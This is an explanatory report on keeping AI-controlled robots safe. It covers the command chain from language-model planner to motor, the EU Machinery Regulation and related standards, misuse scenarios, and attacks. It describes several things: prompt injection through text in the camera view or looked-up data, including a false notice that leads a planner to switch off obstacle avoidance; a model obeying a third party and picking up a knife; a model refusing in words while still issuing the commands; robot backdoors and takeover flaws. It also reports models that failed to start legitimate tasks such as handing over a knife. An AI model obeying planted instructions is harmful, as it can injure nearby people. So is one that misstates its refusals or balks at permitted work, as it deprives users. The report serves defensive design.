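# Preventing unsafe physical actions by AI-controlled robots: misuse scenarios, limits on actuator commands and sandboxed execution

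## How a command travels from an AI model to a motor

Most industrial robots repeat movements that an engineer programmed and tested beforehand. A newer kind takes requests in ordinary language, and an AI model works out the movements while the robot is running. This makes the robot far more flexible, but nobody has tested the exact movement before it happens. A careless instruction, a model error or a malicious request can crush someone's hand or start a fire. Engineers therefore place safeguards between the model and the motors: fixed limits on speed and force, filters that correct individual commands, checks on the plan, and sandboxes, which are restricted environments for running any code the model writes.

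A request passes through several layers of software and electronics before the robot moves. These layers run at very different speeds and handle different information, so it matters where each safeguard sits.

### From request to movement

The chain usually starts with a planner, a language model that breaks a request such as "clear the table" into steps, tool calls or program code for the robot to carry out. Planners are slow. In *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), general-purpose models directed a simulated robot arm step by step, and a single tabletop task took about 245 seconds on average with two of OpenAI's models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. Some of that time was overhead in the subscription software the team used to reach the models, so direct access might be quicker, but each decision would still take seconds.

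A robot often has a translation step between the planner and the rest of its system. The survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues, 2026) describes this step as the module that turns the plan into function calls, short programs or basic motor instructions. Cameras and other sensors then report the outcome to the planner, which can revise its next step.

The next layer is the learned controller, a trained model that determines how the robot moves. The dominant type is the vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and an instruction in words and outputs robot movements many times a second. The survey *Embodied Robot Manipulation in the Era of Foundation Models* (2025) distinguishes planners, which produce structured guidance, from learned controllers, which produce motion commands that the next layer down can execute directly.

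Rates of 10 to 50 commands a second are typical. In *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a VLA on a real arm at 15 commands a second, and *LeVERB* (2025) describes a humanoid robot that receives 50 sets of joint positions a second. Some designs go faster by splitting the work. In Helix, described in *Leap-VLA* (2026), a large vision-language model runs 7 to 9 times a second and feeds a much smaller controller that runs 200 times a second.

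The model often cannot compute a fresh command in the time available. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, give the example of π0, a VLA with 3 billion parameters that is meant to supply a command every 20 milliseconds. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) reports that π0 takes 76 milliseconds to generate its output on a high-end graphics card. VLAs therefore produce commands in batches, which the robot carries out in order. The later commands in each batch are based on an old camera image.

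Below the learned controller, a low-level motor controller runs about 1,000 times a second. It compares the measured position and speed of each joint with the commanded values and corrects the difference. This layer is conventional control engineering and contains no AI model. The two-armed robot in *AthenaZero* (2026) runs such a loop 1,000 times a second. The loop's output goes to the motor drives, the power electronics that regulate the current in each motor 16,000 times a second.

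The last link is the actuator, meaning a motor, valve or other part that turns a command signal into movement or force. In an electric motor the torque (turning force) is proportional to the current, so a drive can convert a torque command into a current with a single division:

i = τ / k

Here i is the current, τ the commanded torque and k the motor's torque constant. A motor with a constant of 0.1 newton-metres per ampere needs 20 amperes to produce 2 newton-metres. Other robots start from a commanded speed. In the construction robot *Tripody* (2026), one loop in the drive turns the speed error into a target current, and a faster loop turns the current error into a voltage.

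| Level | Typical rate | What a command contains | What the command leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model planner | One decision every few seconds, or slower | A goal, a step in words, a tool call or code | Often the path, speed and force |
| VLA or other learned controller | 10 to 50 a second | Tool velocity, rotation and gripper setting, or joint positions | What the tool is holding, who is nearby |
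| Low-level motor controller | About 1,000 a second | Position, speed or torque for each joint | The task, and all objects and people |
| Power electronics | Several thousand a second or more | Current or voltage for one motor | Everything outside that motor |

### A robot in a shared workplace

To illustrate the timing, suppose a wheeled robot with one arm fetches and hands over objects in a workplace it shares with people. The gripper at the end of its arm moves at up to 1.0 m/s. The learned controller issues 20 commands a second, the robot brakes at 4 m/s², and its sensors take 0.1 seconds to detect a person who steps into its way.

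At 20 commands a second, commands are 0.05 seconds apart. At its full speed of 1.0 m/s, the tool moves 5 cm in that time, so a safeguard that inspects commands one at a time can act only once every 5 cm. The low-level controller runs 1,000 cycles a second, so it can act every millimetre.

The model receives camera images much less often than it issues commands, as *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out. OpenVLA-OFT, one of the VLAs tested in the paper, takes in a new image only once every eight commands. At 20 commands a second, that is every 0.4 seconds, in which the tool of the example robot could travel 40 cm. If a hand enters the tool's path just after an image is taken, it has no effect on the model's output until the batch of eight commands runs out.

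The mismatch is even larger for the planner. When Zhu and colleagues tried a general-purpose model as a safety reviewer, each check took about 20 seconds. A check that slow is usable only while the robot stands still and waits for the result.

### What a check at one level misses

A VLA command of the kind Hu and colleagues describe consists of seven numbers: three for the velocity of the tool, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. Checking those numbers can show that the tool is moving too fast or heading for an obstacle, but the numbers are the same whether the gripper holds a spoon or a knife. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* that a filter on physical motion cannot detect that handing over a knife is dangerous in context, while a model that can make that judgement is too slow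 to prevent a collision.

A check of only the goal in the planner's output can miss hazards in the route. In one of Zhu and colleagues' tests, the instruction was to put a cup of milk in a basket, a harmless goal. GPT-6 Astra reached the right basket but carried the cup directly over a power strip on the way.

Even a check on the command itself depends on how the lower layers carry it out. Cui and colleagues replayed the same batch of eight commands in simulation at two control rates. The tool moved 4.8 cm at 20 commands a second, the rate for which the model was trained, and 17.4 cm when the control loop was set to 5 a second. This was a single replay and gives no average, but the mechanism is general because the lower layers set the scale and duration of the motion a command produces. A limit on command values therefore protects people only if somebody has also verified the settings in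 those layers.

The form of the link between layers also determines what a safeguard can examine. Some systems connect the planner and the VLA through subtask instructions in words, which a person or another model can read. The two models in Helix are connected by a vector of numbers, in an encoding they learned during training. A rule such as "no hot liquids near people" can't be applied to that vector, so the designer has to apply it before or after that link.

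Kim and colleagues argue in a position paper that a robot needs separate safeguards at several levels, some to check whether a decision is appropriate and others to check whether a motion is physically safe. The paper does not measure how well this arrangement works, but the examples above suggest that no single point in the chain has all the information a safety decision needs.

### Where unsafe commands come from

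The simplest source of unsafe commands is model error, where the user asks for something reasonable and the model gets it wrong. When Hu and colleagues added obstacles to standard simulated tasks, the vision-language-action model (VLA) π0.5 finished only about 17% of episodes without a collision. They chose the obstacle positions to provoke collisions, so the figure doesn't indicate how often π0.5 would collide with things in ordinary use, but it does show that a VLA can be good at a task and still not reliably avoid obstacles.

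With careless or unintended use, by contrast, the request itself is the problem, although nobody means harm. Zhu and colleagues' benchmark includes a user who says "Put the pan in my hands" after the pan has been on the heat, so a robot that does exactly as told will burn the user.

In deliberate misuse, an authorised user wants the harmful result. Passwords and access controls do not prevent this, because the user is allowed to operate the robot. Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) reports that researchers got an AI-controlled robot to deliver an explosive device despite the manufacturer's guardrails.

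Finally, an outsider can take over, sometimes only by influencing the model. In one simulated run by Zhu and colleagues, GPT-6.1 Sol followed a third party's instruction and picked up a knife when the user had asked for ketchup. An intruder who reaches the robot's internal network could send commands directly to the motor controller, bypassing every safeguard on the model. Huang and colleagues consider a less powerful attacker more common, one who knows which language model the robot uses but can't access its motor controllers or hardware safety filters. Limits in those lower layers still restrict what this attacker can make the robot do.

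The source of an unsafe command matters most near the top of the chain, where better training addresses model mistakes and stronger authentication addresses intruders. At the motor, a current of 20 amperes produces the same torque whether it began as a model's mistake or an intruder's command. This is a good reason to place some limits close to the motor that work regardless of who or what caused the movement. Such limits also help when no command was at fault, such as when a person walks into a moving arm. Kim and colleagues list disturbances and unexpected contact among the risks.

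### Why a refusal in words does not settle the matter

Training a chatbot to decline harmful requests does not reliably protect a robot that runs on the same model. Requests to a robot are rarely harmful in themselves, so a text filter often cannot detect the danger from the wording. George Pappas, the senior author of the research that Penn Engineering describes, says that pouring hot water into a mug is fine but pouring it onto someone's hand is not. Huang and colleagues note that "move forward" is safe in open space but can be catastrophic next to a cliff or a person.

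Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HazardArena* with pairs of simulated scenes that require practically the same movement but give the objects different roles. In one pair, the robot places a power bank on a tray in the safe scene and on a stovetop in the dangerous one. They trained four VLAs on only the safe scenes and tested them on both. As training went on, the models became better at the safe tasks and also completed more of the dangerous ones, although they had never received a dangerous instruction in training. The same pattern appeared on a physical arm. A model that fails at a dangerous task may only lack the skill to do it, but success on the paired safe task rules out that explanation.

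Adding examples of refusal to the training data did not solve the problem. Chen and colleagues found that the models learned surface patterns and made mistakes when safe and unsafe scenes looked or sounded alike. Huang and colleagues cite research in which a language model refused a request in its written reply but still generated the commands to carry it out.

Even the most capable general-purpose models can cause harm when they control a robot. Zhu and colleagues gave five of them 13 tasks each on a physical arm, with harmless props, and counted a run as harmful if it caused damage or probably would have without intervention. Every model had harmful runs, from 2 of 13 for GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon to 10 for Grok 4.7. Claude Opus 5.5 put a phone in a bowl of water. Thirteen runs per model are too few to estimate a precise rate, and part of Grok 4.7's count came from unsteady movement,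 which has little to do with judgement.

Refusing more often does not solve the problem either, because a robot that stops working whenever a person is near is of little use in a shared workplace. In one physical task, the robot had to move a cleaver around a person's hand, and in another it had to hand a person a small knife. Four of the five models never completed either task safely, and in many trials they did not start the movement.

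### Four places to stop a command

- **The plan.** A reviewer, human or automatic, can reject the planner's proposed steps before the robot moves at all.
- **The code.** A sandbox can restrict which files, network addresses and devices a model's program is able to reach.
- **The single command.** A filter between the learned controller and the motors can block or correct each movement command, which on the example robot means once every 5 cm at full speed.
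- **Motor power.** A safety circuit can cut the power to the motors whatever the software above is doing, although a moving arm still needs some distance to come to rest.

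## What the law and the standards require designers to foresee

No manufacturer can make a robot safe against everything a person might do with it, so machinery law and safety standards require designers to plan for the use described in the instructions and for misuse that is predictable from ordinary human behaviour. In January 2027, detailed European Union rules of this kind take effect for machines that learn or act on their own.

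### Intended use and foreseeable misuse

The basic vocabulary comes from ISO 12100, the international standard on risk assessment for machinery. Its 2010 edition defines intended use as use in line with the instructions, and reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that the designer did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour. The standard's examples include carelessness, reflex reactions when something goes wrong, taking the easiest way through a task, pressure to keep the machine running, and the behaviour of children.

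The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, contains almost the same definition. It applies from 20 January 2027. The text first published said 14 January, but the European Union corrected the date a few days later.

The manufacturer controls what counts as intended use because it writes the instructions, but foreseeable misuse depends on how people behave. A manual that forbids carrying hot drinks does not release the manufacturer from its duty if somebody will predictably ask the robot for coffee. Misuse is harder to foresee when a robot takes requests in ordinary language, because users can ask for anything they can put into words. If consumers may use the machine, the manufacturer also has to allow for their lack of professional knowledge and experience.

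The European Union describes a limit to this duty in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede a law's articles. A machine fails the requirements only under conditions that "could result from lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". The designer therefore has to expect someone to ask a robot to hand over a hot pan, which is lawful. But ordering a robot to deliver an explosive device, as in the research that Penn Engineering describes, is usually a crime, so on this wording the manufacturer need not have designed against it. Recitals only guide the interpretation of a law, however, so a court could still set a different limit.

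### Remove the hazard, then protect, then warn

Annex III of the Machinery Regulation lists the essential health and safety requirements, which are mandatory for machines the Regulation covers. The manufacturer starts with a risk assessment. The manufacturer sets the limits of the machine, including any foreseeable misuse, identifies the hazards, estimates how likely and how severe an injury would be, and then decides whether it has to reduce the risk.

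Section 1.1.2 sets the order of safety measures. The manufacturer must first eliminate the hazard or, if that is impossible, minimise the risk through design. It must then add protective measures against the remaining risks. It may turn to warnings, training and protective equipment only after taking these steps.

The example robot's arm could hit somebody. A lighter arm or a weaker motor reduces this risk by design. A sensor that detects people and stops the arm is a protective measure, and an instruction in the manual to keep clear is a warning. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests is at best a protective measure, because the arm can still hit just as hard. If a weaker motor would do the job, the manufacturer should not fit a stronger one and rely on refusals.

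Where the state of the art makes an objective of the requirements unattainable, the manufacturer must come as close to it as possible. Section 1.1.2 also requires a design that prevents abnormal use that would create a risk, so a warning alone is not enough when a design change could have stopped the misuse.

Robots with learned controllers often change after sale, so the risk assessment has to include software updates that the manufacturer already foresees and hazards from any intended evolution in the machine's behaviour. An unforeseen change can make someone other than the manufacturer responsible. Suppose the company that bought the example robot replaces its VLA with one that makes the arm move in new ways. This is a "substantial modification" if the new model creates a hazard or increases a risk, and addressing it takes a new protective device that requires changes to the existing safety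 control system. The company must then carry out a new conformity assessment, the procedure that demonstrates that a machine meets the requirements.

### Faults, errors and attacks

Section 1.1.9 deals with corruption, meaning accidental or deliberate interference with the hardware, software or data on which safety depends. Connecting another device to the machine, directly or remotely, must not lead to a hazardous situation. The manufacturer must identify and protect safety-critical software and data, and the machine must collect evidence of any intervention in its software, legitimate or not. The clause on remote devices arguably covers a planner that sends its steps over a network from a remote server. If so, a compromised server must not be able to make the robot dangerous, which is hard to ensure unless the robot enforces some limits itself.

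Section 1.2.1 requires the control system to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that would lead to a hazardous situation. Hardware faults, errors in the control logic and foreseeable human errors must not lead to a hazardous situation either. The European Union expects the measures against attackers to be proportionate, so a manufacturer does not have to defeat every conceivable attack.

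These clauses cover the sources of unsafe commands unevenly:

| Source of the unsafe command | Main requirement in Annex III |
|---|---|
| Model error | Errors in the control logic must not lead to hazardous situations (1.2.1) |
| Careless or unintended use | The designer must envisage foreseeable misuse (1.1.2) and foreseeable human errors (1.2.1) |
| Deliberate misuse by an authorised user | No express requirement, unless the user tampers with safety-critical hardware, software or data (1.1.9) |
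| Outside attacker | The control system must withstand reasonably foreseeable attempts (1.2.1), and the manufacturer must protect safety-critical software (1.1.9) |

Nothing in these sections clearly obliges the manufacturer to recognise criminal intent when an authorised user asks the robot for a harmful result. The regulation does not define "third party", but the term fits an intruder better than the robot's own operator. A request in words also leaves the software intact, so it is not obviously corruption. The general safety limits still apply to the authorised user's commands.

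Manufacturers also need a standard that explains how to meet the cybersecurity requirements. According to draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), EN 50742, a European standard for sections 1.1.9 and 1.2.1, was due for publication in October 2026, about three months before the regulation applies. Many position papers asked for a delay to align the duties with the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general law on the security of digital products. The Commission replied in April that it did not foresee one.

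### Limits on what a learning machine may do

The manufacturer sets the limits of each safety function in its risk assessment. A safety function is one whose failure could raise the risk of injury, such as a monitored speed limit. Section 1.2.1 prohibits later changes to settings or rules, by the operator or the machine, that could create a hazardous situation, including during the learning phase. The example robot could learn a better route to a shelf, but it could not learn to exceed a safety limit of 1.0 m/s. A straightforward way to comply is to store the limit where the learned controller cannot change it.

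Control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy must also not cause the machine to act beyond its "defined task and movement space". They must be able to record data on their safety-related decisions, and each record must be kept for one year. It must be possible to correct the machine at all times.

A movement space is fairly easy to turn into an engineering limit, since software can compare the robot's position with a boundary on a map, but a task is much harder to define. Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, points out that the user often decides what a robot does and where, and that both change frequently. A new arm or a software update may also require a wider definition. He expects technical standards to work out the details. For a robot that accepts open-ended requests, a definition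 such as "fetching and handing over objects" would allow a knife as well as a spoon, while a list of every permitted object would remove much of the flexibility the AI model provides.

The regulation has separate rules for autonomous mobile machinery, which would include the wheeled example robot. According to Mahler, such a machine must either stay within a specified zone or be able to detect obstacles, depending on the risk assessment. It must also have a supervisory function that lets a person remotely stop it, start it or move it to a safe state. The regulation does not specify how closely a person must watch the machine.

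### Independent assessment of machine-learned safety functions

Manufacturers can assess many machines themselves, but for the six categories in Annex I, Part A, they must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess conformity. Two of these categories concern machine learning: safety components with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to ensure a safety function, and machines with such systems built in. For those machines, the obligation covers only the built-in system.

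The European Union justifies the stricter treatment by saying that characteristics of these systems, including their dependence on data and their opacity, could make harm more likely and more severe. Conventional safety electronics, such as logic units for safety functions and devices that detect people, are in Part B of the annex and have an easier conformity procedure. The European Commission explained to the expert group that manufacturers of Part B products can declare conformity themselves if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Harmonised standards are European standards whose use gives a legal presumption of conformity.

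This gives manufacturers a reason to keep the safety function simple and separate from the AI model. On the example robot, a VLA could move the arm while a conventional scanner and safety controller stop it when a person comes too close. Because the VLA then performs no safety function, it doesn't need assessment by a notified body on those grounds. If the risk assessment relies on the VLA to keep the arm away from people, the VLA performs a safety function even if the manufacturer calls it something else.

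The separation makes the safety function easier to test, but it may make detection worse, because a learned vision system may recognise a crouching person or a hand behind a box that a simple scanner misses. The rules permit such a system to perform a safety function, but they make it slower and more expensive to bring to market.

Manufacturers also have to know whether a model counts as self-evolving, but the regulation does not define the term. Most deployed models learn only during training and then keep their parameters fixed. Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that these frozen models count too, because their behaviour emerged from learning and remains hard to predict. Intertek sells assurance services for AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in a broad reading. It cites expert interpretations but does not name them.

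The regulation's text supports both readings. It treats self-evolving systems strictly because they are opaque and depend on data, which is as true of a frozen neural network as of one that keeps learning. Yet "self-evolving" most naturally describes something that still changes, and a recital exempts software that is "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions". A frozen network arguably meets the first condition, but it is doubtful that it meets the second, because it was trained on data.

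The answer also affects the rule on task and movement space, which uses the same term. On the narrow reading, that rule would not cover a robot run by a frozen VLA, although the general requirements on faults, errors and attacks would still apply. The European Commission is preparing a guide to the regulation with a subgroup on AI, but the guide will not be binding. IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety firm, says the chapters released so far are drafts and may change. Until there is an authoritative answer, a manufacturer that uses a frozen model for a safety function takes a legal risk if it skips assessment by a notified body.

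### Why machinery left the AI Act's direct regime

A second EU law, the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), was due to apply to the same components. It sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and record keeping. In 2024, Mahler expected that a machine-learned emergency stop would have to comply with both laws.

The European Union changed this with Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026. It moved machinery to a part of the AI Act's annex where most of the high-risk duties no longer apply directly. The Commission must instead use a delegated act to add matching requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. Parliament and the Council give the Commission the power to adopt such acts, and either can block them. The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028 and also reflect the AI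 Act's rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.

The legislators' stated reason was that the two laws might overlap. They wanted simpler, sector-specific rules for AI-enabled machinery, with a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, writes in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that manufacturers will not, in principle, need separate assessments for the AI component and the complete machine. It adds that how well the new arrangement works will depend on what the delegated act contains.

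In a 2026 article in Social Europe, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) objects that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplication and that the change leaves workers without equivalent AI-specific rules until the delegated act applies. Manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act in the meantime, but the ETUC replies that a standard can only explain how to meet a legal requirement, not create a protection the law lacks. It gives the example of a forklift whose AI-controlled emergency brake fails to recognise a worker and leaves no record that would reveal the cause.

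The objection about timing needs qualifying, because the Omnibus also postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties for AI in other regulated products to 2 August 2028. Machinery manufacturers would therefore probably not have had to comply any earlier under the old arrangement. Under the AI Act, however, the duties would have started automatically on the set date. They now depend on a further legal act, so they could be delayed if the Commission is late. The ETUC's claim that the Machinery Regulation contains no equivalent AI-specific obligations is also too broad, because sections 1.1.9 and 1.2.1 partly cover cybersecurity. The claim is stronger on data governance and bias.

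The unions also fear that a narrower definition of "safety component" could take systems such as the forklift brake out of the high-risk category. Under the wording the European Union adopted in the Omnibus, AI used only for convenience, efficiency or other purposes unrelated to safety is not a safety component. A system whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts as one, so the forklift brake should remain covered. A planner that a manufacturer markets as a convenience feature could be harder to classify, because its mistakes can injure people.

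### Which standard covers which robot

The regulation sets objectives and leaves most technical solutions to standards. The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which has one part for the robot and another for the complete application in which a company installs it. The 2025 edition explicitly states requirements for safety functions, many of which the 2011 edition only implied. This helps when a learned controller issues the commands, because an assessor can test a named stop or speed limit without understanding the model. The new edition also requires cybersecurity measures where an attack could affect safety, and it incorporates guidance on robots that work close to people, including limits on speed and force.

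ISO 10218 leaves out many of the places where people may meet AI-controlled robots. It excludes consumer products, service robots to which the public has access, medical and healthcare robots, and robots for defence or law enforcement. The Machinery Regulation also excludes machines specially built for military or police purposes, research machines for temporary use in laboratories, and many household appliances.

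ISO 13482 is the standard for robots that serve people directly. Its 2014 edition covers three types of personal care robot: mobile servants, robots that physically assist a person, and robots that carry people. ISO has been working on a revision that extends the standard to service robots more generally. The 2014 edition predates VLAs, so designers have to apply its general requirements to a type of controller its drafters did not have in mind.

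Which standard applies can therefore depend on where the robot works. If the example robot hands parts to trained staff in a factory, ISO 10218 is the natural starting point for its arm, while its wheeled base needs a standard for mobile machines. If the same robot hands towels to hotel guests, it counts as a service robot and falls outside ISO 10218, although its arm is just as dangerous.

Humanoids fit poorly into either standard because many have to balance actively. Cutting the power stops an ordinary arm, but it can make a two-legged robot fall on somebody. ISO is developing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright. In 2025 it was still a working draft, with several rounds of comments and votes normally to follow. It covers only industrial robots, so it would not settle the requirements for a humanoid in a private home.

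ISO 12100 is also under revision. According to the European Commission's minutes, France warned that the draft appears incompatible with the Machinery Regulation, which requires physical barriers against certain mechanical hazards. The draft would allow alternatives where fixed or interlocked guards are impractical. This matters for robots that move among people, because a fence would often defeat their purpose. The group broadly agreed that the draft should be better aligned with the regulation.

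### The United States and China

The United States has no general equivalent of the Machinery Regulation. Federal workplace law places the main duty on employers, who must keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration has no standard for robots and relies on this general duty and on broader rules, such as those on machine guarding. The American standard for industrial robots, ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, adopts ISO 10218:2025. It is voluntary, but inspectors can use such standards as evidence that an industry recognises a hazard. For robots in the home, the Consumer Product Safety Commission can act against dangerous products but does not generally approve products before sale.

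China relies largely on national standards based on international ones. Its GB 11291 series adopts earlier editions of ISO 10218, and GB/T 36530 is based on ISO 13482. In late 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology set up a technical committee to develop standards for humanoid robots and embodied AI, the Chinese industry's usual term for AI that controls a physical body.

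## Misuse scenarios and the constraints they call for

The law and the standards require designers to foresee misuse, but they do not list the ways people might misuse a robot that takes requests in ordinary language. Designers therefore write scenarios that record who does what, how the robot moves as a result and who could get hurt. A useful scenario leads to a constraint that an engineer can build and test.

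### How researchers sort the threats

Several research groups have published threat taxonomies that designers can use as checklists, although each sorts the threats differently. Huang and colleagues start from the type of attack on the planner. Jailbreaking gets a model to ignore its safety training, a backdoor is a hidden trigger built into the model, and prompt injection feeds the model malicious input.

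Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha (2026), in *From Prompt to Physical Actuation*, model a ground robot that depends on a nearby server and a language model in the cloud. Outside data enters protected parts of this system at six points: the user's interface, the link to the language model, an external camera, outside information services, the wireless link to the robot, and the robot's contact with its surroundings. Ordinary cyberattacks, attacks on machine perception and attacks through language often occur at the same point, so securing only the network or only the model leaves gaps.

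*$\alpha^3$-SecBench* (Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah, 2026) lists 175 types of threat to drones across seven layers, from the sensors to the language model. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) sorts threats by the harm they cause, whether physical, informational, economic or social.

The same event can fall into different categories. When an attacker alters messages between the robot and its cloud model, Huang and colleagues classify this as prompt injection, while Nagaraja and colleagues classify it as a conventional cyberattack. In a company, the label may determine whether the AI team or the network team handles it.

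The taxonomies also differ in what they leave out. Nagaraja and colleagues exclude poisoned training data and tampered models because the operator in their example rents a cloud model and does not control its training. Huang and colleagues count backdoors among the three main types of attack. A company that downloads a VLA and trains it further should include backdoors, since it controls part of the training.

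Researchers disagree more deeply about whether a threat needs an attacker. Ferrag and colleagues study hostile interference, while Nagaraja and colleagues include a "malicious or unwitting user". In *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*, Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that many failures come from neither a manipulated model nor a conventional attack on the machine. A plan can match the user's intention and still ignore friction, force or timing. Designers who work only from lists of attacks will miss these cases, including most careless requests.

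### Robots in front of an audience

A robot may be safe among trained staff but dangerous around the public. Two incidents in China in 2026 involved children at shows with humanoid robots made by Unitree.

On 21 March, a robot performing inside a cordoned area at a dance show in Shaanxi province struck a nearby boy in the face with its outstretched arms. According to NDTV's *Dancing Robot Slaps Child In Face At Public Show In China*, it was apparently a Unitree G1, a model that weighs about 35 kg. Handlers pulled the robot away, but it continued its programmed routine.

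In the second case, a G1 kicked a boy in the stomach during a martial-arts show at a tourist attraction in Xinjiang. NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* cites Shanghai Daily, which reported that the boy was not seriously hurt and that his mother thought the staff were slow to react. Enikos.gr's *Βίντεο* reproduces a social media post that dates the show to 1 June, Children's Day. It adds that the cause is unknown and that the robot briefly lost its balance, then carried on.

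It is also unclear who or what controlled the robot in Xinjiang. Notizie.it's *Cina, robot colpisce un bambino con un calcio nello stomaco* mentions online accounts that a staff member was operating it remotely, but no official source has confirmed them. The Shaanxi robot was following a programmed routine, so that incident is poor evidence of bad judgement by an AI model and better evidence of a missing safeguard. A robot that stops when a person comes within reach protects the child whether the kick came from a model, a stored program or a remote operator.

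According to NDTV, the G1 is intended for research, education and commercial use. A paid show is arguably commercial, so neither case is clearly outside the intended use. The risk still depends on the audience, because a blow at the height of an adult's chest can hit a child in the face. The cordon in Shaanxi did not prevent the blow, and the space kept clear around a humanoid must also include the distance it can stumble.

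NDTV describes a third incident, at a school sports day in Xinjiang in May, where a robot tripped and then kicked at the performers around it. NDTV attributes the incident to the number of people present but gives no evidence. Whatever the cause, a robot that has fallen should end its routine and wait for a person to restart it.

A robot can also hurt someone without touching them. In March, according to NDTV, police in Macau took away a Unitree robot after it frightened an elderly woman so badly that she needed hospital treatment. A limit on how close a robot may come to strangers might have protected her, but limits on force would not have.

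### Safeguards that cost time

People sometimes disable a safeguard because it gets in their way. If the example robot stops for 10 seconds whenever somebody walks past, and this happens 30 times an hour, it loses five minutes of every hour. A worker with a deadline has a reason to tape over the sensor, and ISO 12100 counts this kind of pressure among the causes of foreseeable misuse.

One constraint is that the arm must not move at working speed unless the sensor passes a regular self-test, which a covered sensor would fail. Workers might then find another way to bypass the sensor, so the designer should also reduce unnecessary stops. The benign intervention rate measures how often a safeguard interferes with harmless behaviour. If the robot slowed down for people at a distance and stopped only for those close to the arm, it would lose less time and workers would have less reason to disable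 the sensor.

A supervisor might also raise the speed limit during a busy week, so neither the operator nor the learned controller can be allowed to change it.

The planner should not have access to the limit either. Nagaraja and colleagues describe a case in which an outside information service sends the language model a false notice that the site has suspended obstacle avoidance. A planner with a command to switch off obstacle avoidance might then use it. If the planner has no such command, the notice can still spoil the plan, but obstacle avoidance stays on.

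### Unclear requests and harmful ones

Small changes in wording can change what a robot does. Huang and colleagues cite research in which "Pick up the red ball from the table" and "Grab the red ball off the table" could lead to different behaviour. Language models cope well with such variation when they only produce text, so the problem seems to arise when words are translated into actions. A test plan should therefore include several phrasings of every important request.

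Vague words can also lead to unsafe force or speed. Ma and colleagues report that robot arms have used too much force or chosen an unstable grip after misinterpreting phrases such as "move quickly" or "clear the area". On the example robot, the planner could respond to "quickly" by reordering tasks or shortening the pauses between them, but it should never raise the maximum speed. If someone says "clear the area" in a room with people and boxes, the planner should ask what to move.

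Researchers have induced robots controlled by language models to accept intentionally harmful requests, and Perlo and colleagues list deliberate collisions with people among the possible results.

In the system that Nagaraja and colleagues model, the user interface checks only the form of a request, and the server passes on whatever plan the language model returns. No component independently checks whether the plan is safe, so safety depends entirely on the model's training. The researchers call the missing component a "semantic firewall". Their analysis draws on published attacks, but they have not tried it on a physical robot, and products with an independent check would do better than the system they model.

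A separate component should therefore review the plan before the robot moves, and each user should have permission only for particular tasks. A new employee might be allowed to ask the example robot for towels and tools but not blades. The system would then refuse a request for a knife without having to infer why the employee wants it.

### Instructions planted in the surroundings

A robot that reads text can come across instructions from people who have no right to give them. Many systems convert camera images into a text description for the planner. Nagaraja and colleagues warn that text in the robot's view can become part of this description, and that the language model may then follow it as an instruction. A misleading image could therefore change the robot's whole plan, whereas in an ordinary vision system it usually causes a wrong label, such as a person identified as a post.

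Information services are harder to monitor. A cloud model may look something up while planning, and the lookup can take place entirely on the provider's computers. The robot's software then has no record of the lookup and can inspect only the finished plan. Planted text can also outlast the attack if the system stores it in memory and reuses it for later tasks.

The main constraint is that only an authenticated user may set a goal or grant a permission. Text that the robot sees or looks up may only inform a plan, for example by showing which shelf holds the towels. This constraint is hard to enforce because a language model receives the user's instructions and the text the robot finds in the same input. The permissions therefore have to be stored in separate software that the model cannot rewrite. The system should also clear or check its memory between tasks.

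A planner that recognised attacks itself would help. Ferrag and colleagues tested 23 language models on drone missions, written as dialogues rather than flown, in which an attack had corrupted the information the model received. Many models noticed a problem and promptly raised an alert, but they were much less accurate at identifying the weakness the attack exploited, and their responses were inconsistent. Overall scores for security, resilience and trustworthy use of tools ranged from 12.9% to 57.1%, and one model made 686 calls to tools that did not exist.

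The test dates from January 2026, so newer models may score higher. If the same pattern holds, a planner is more useful for raising an alarm than for deciding what to do next. On the example robot, an alarm could trigger a fixed response, such as stopping the arm and calling a person.

### Remote takeover

Researchers have repeatedly found flaws in robots already on sale that could give an intruder full control of the robot's computer.

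Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reported a backdoor in a Unitree robot. The company replied in April 2025 that its newer models, including the Go2 robot dog and its humanoids, had a more secure version and were unaffected. That September, security researchers disclosed a different flaw in those newer robots. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), the flaw gave an attacker within wireless range full control of two four-legged models and two humanoids. A compromised robot could then take over others nearby without human help.

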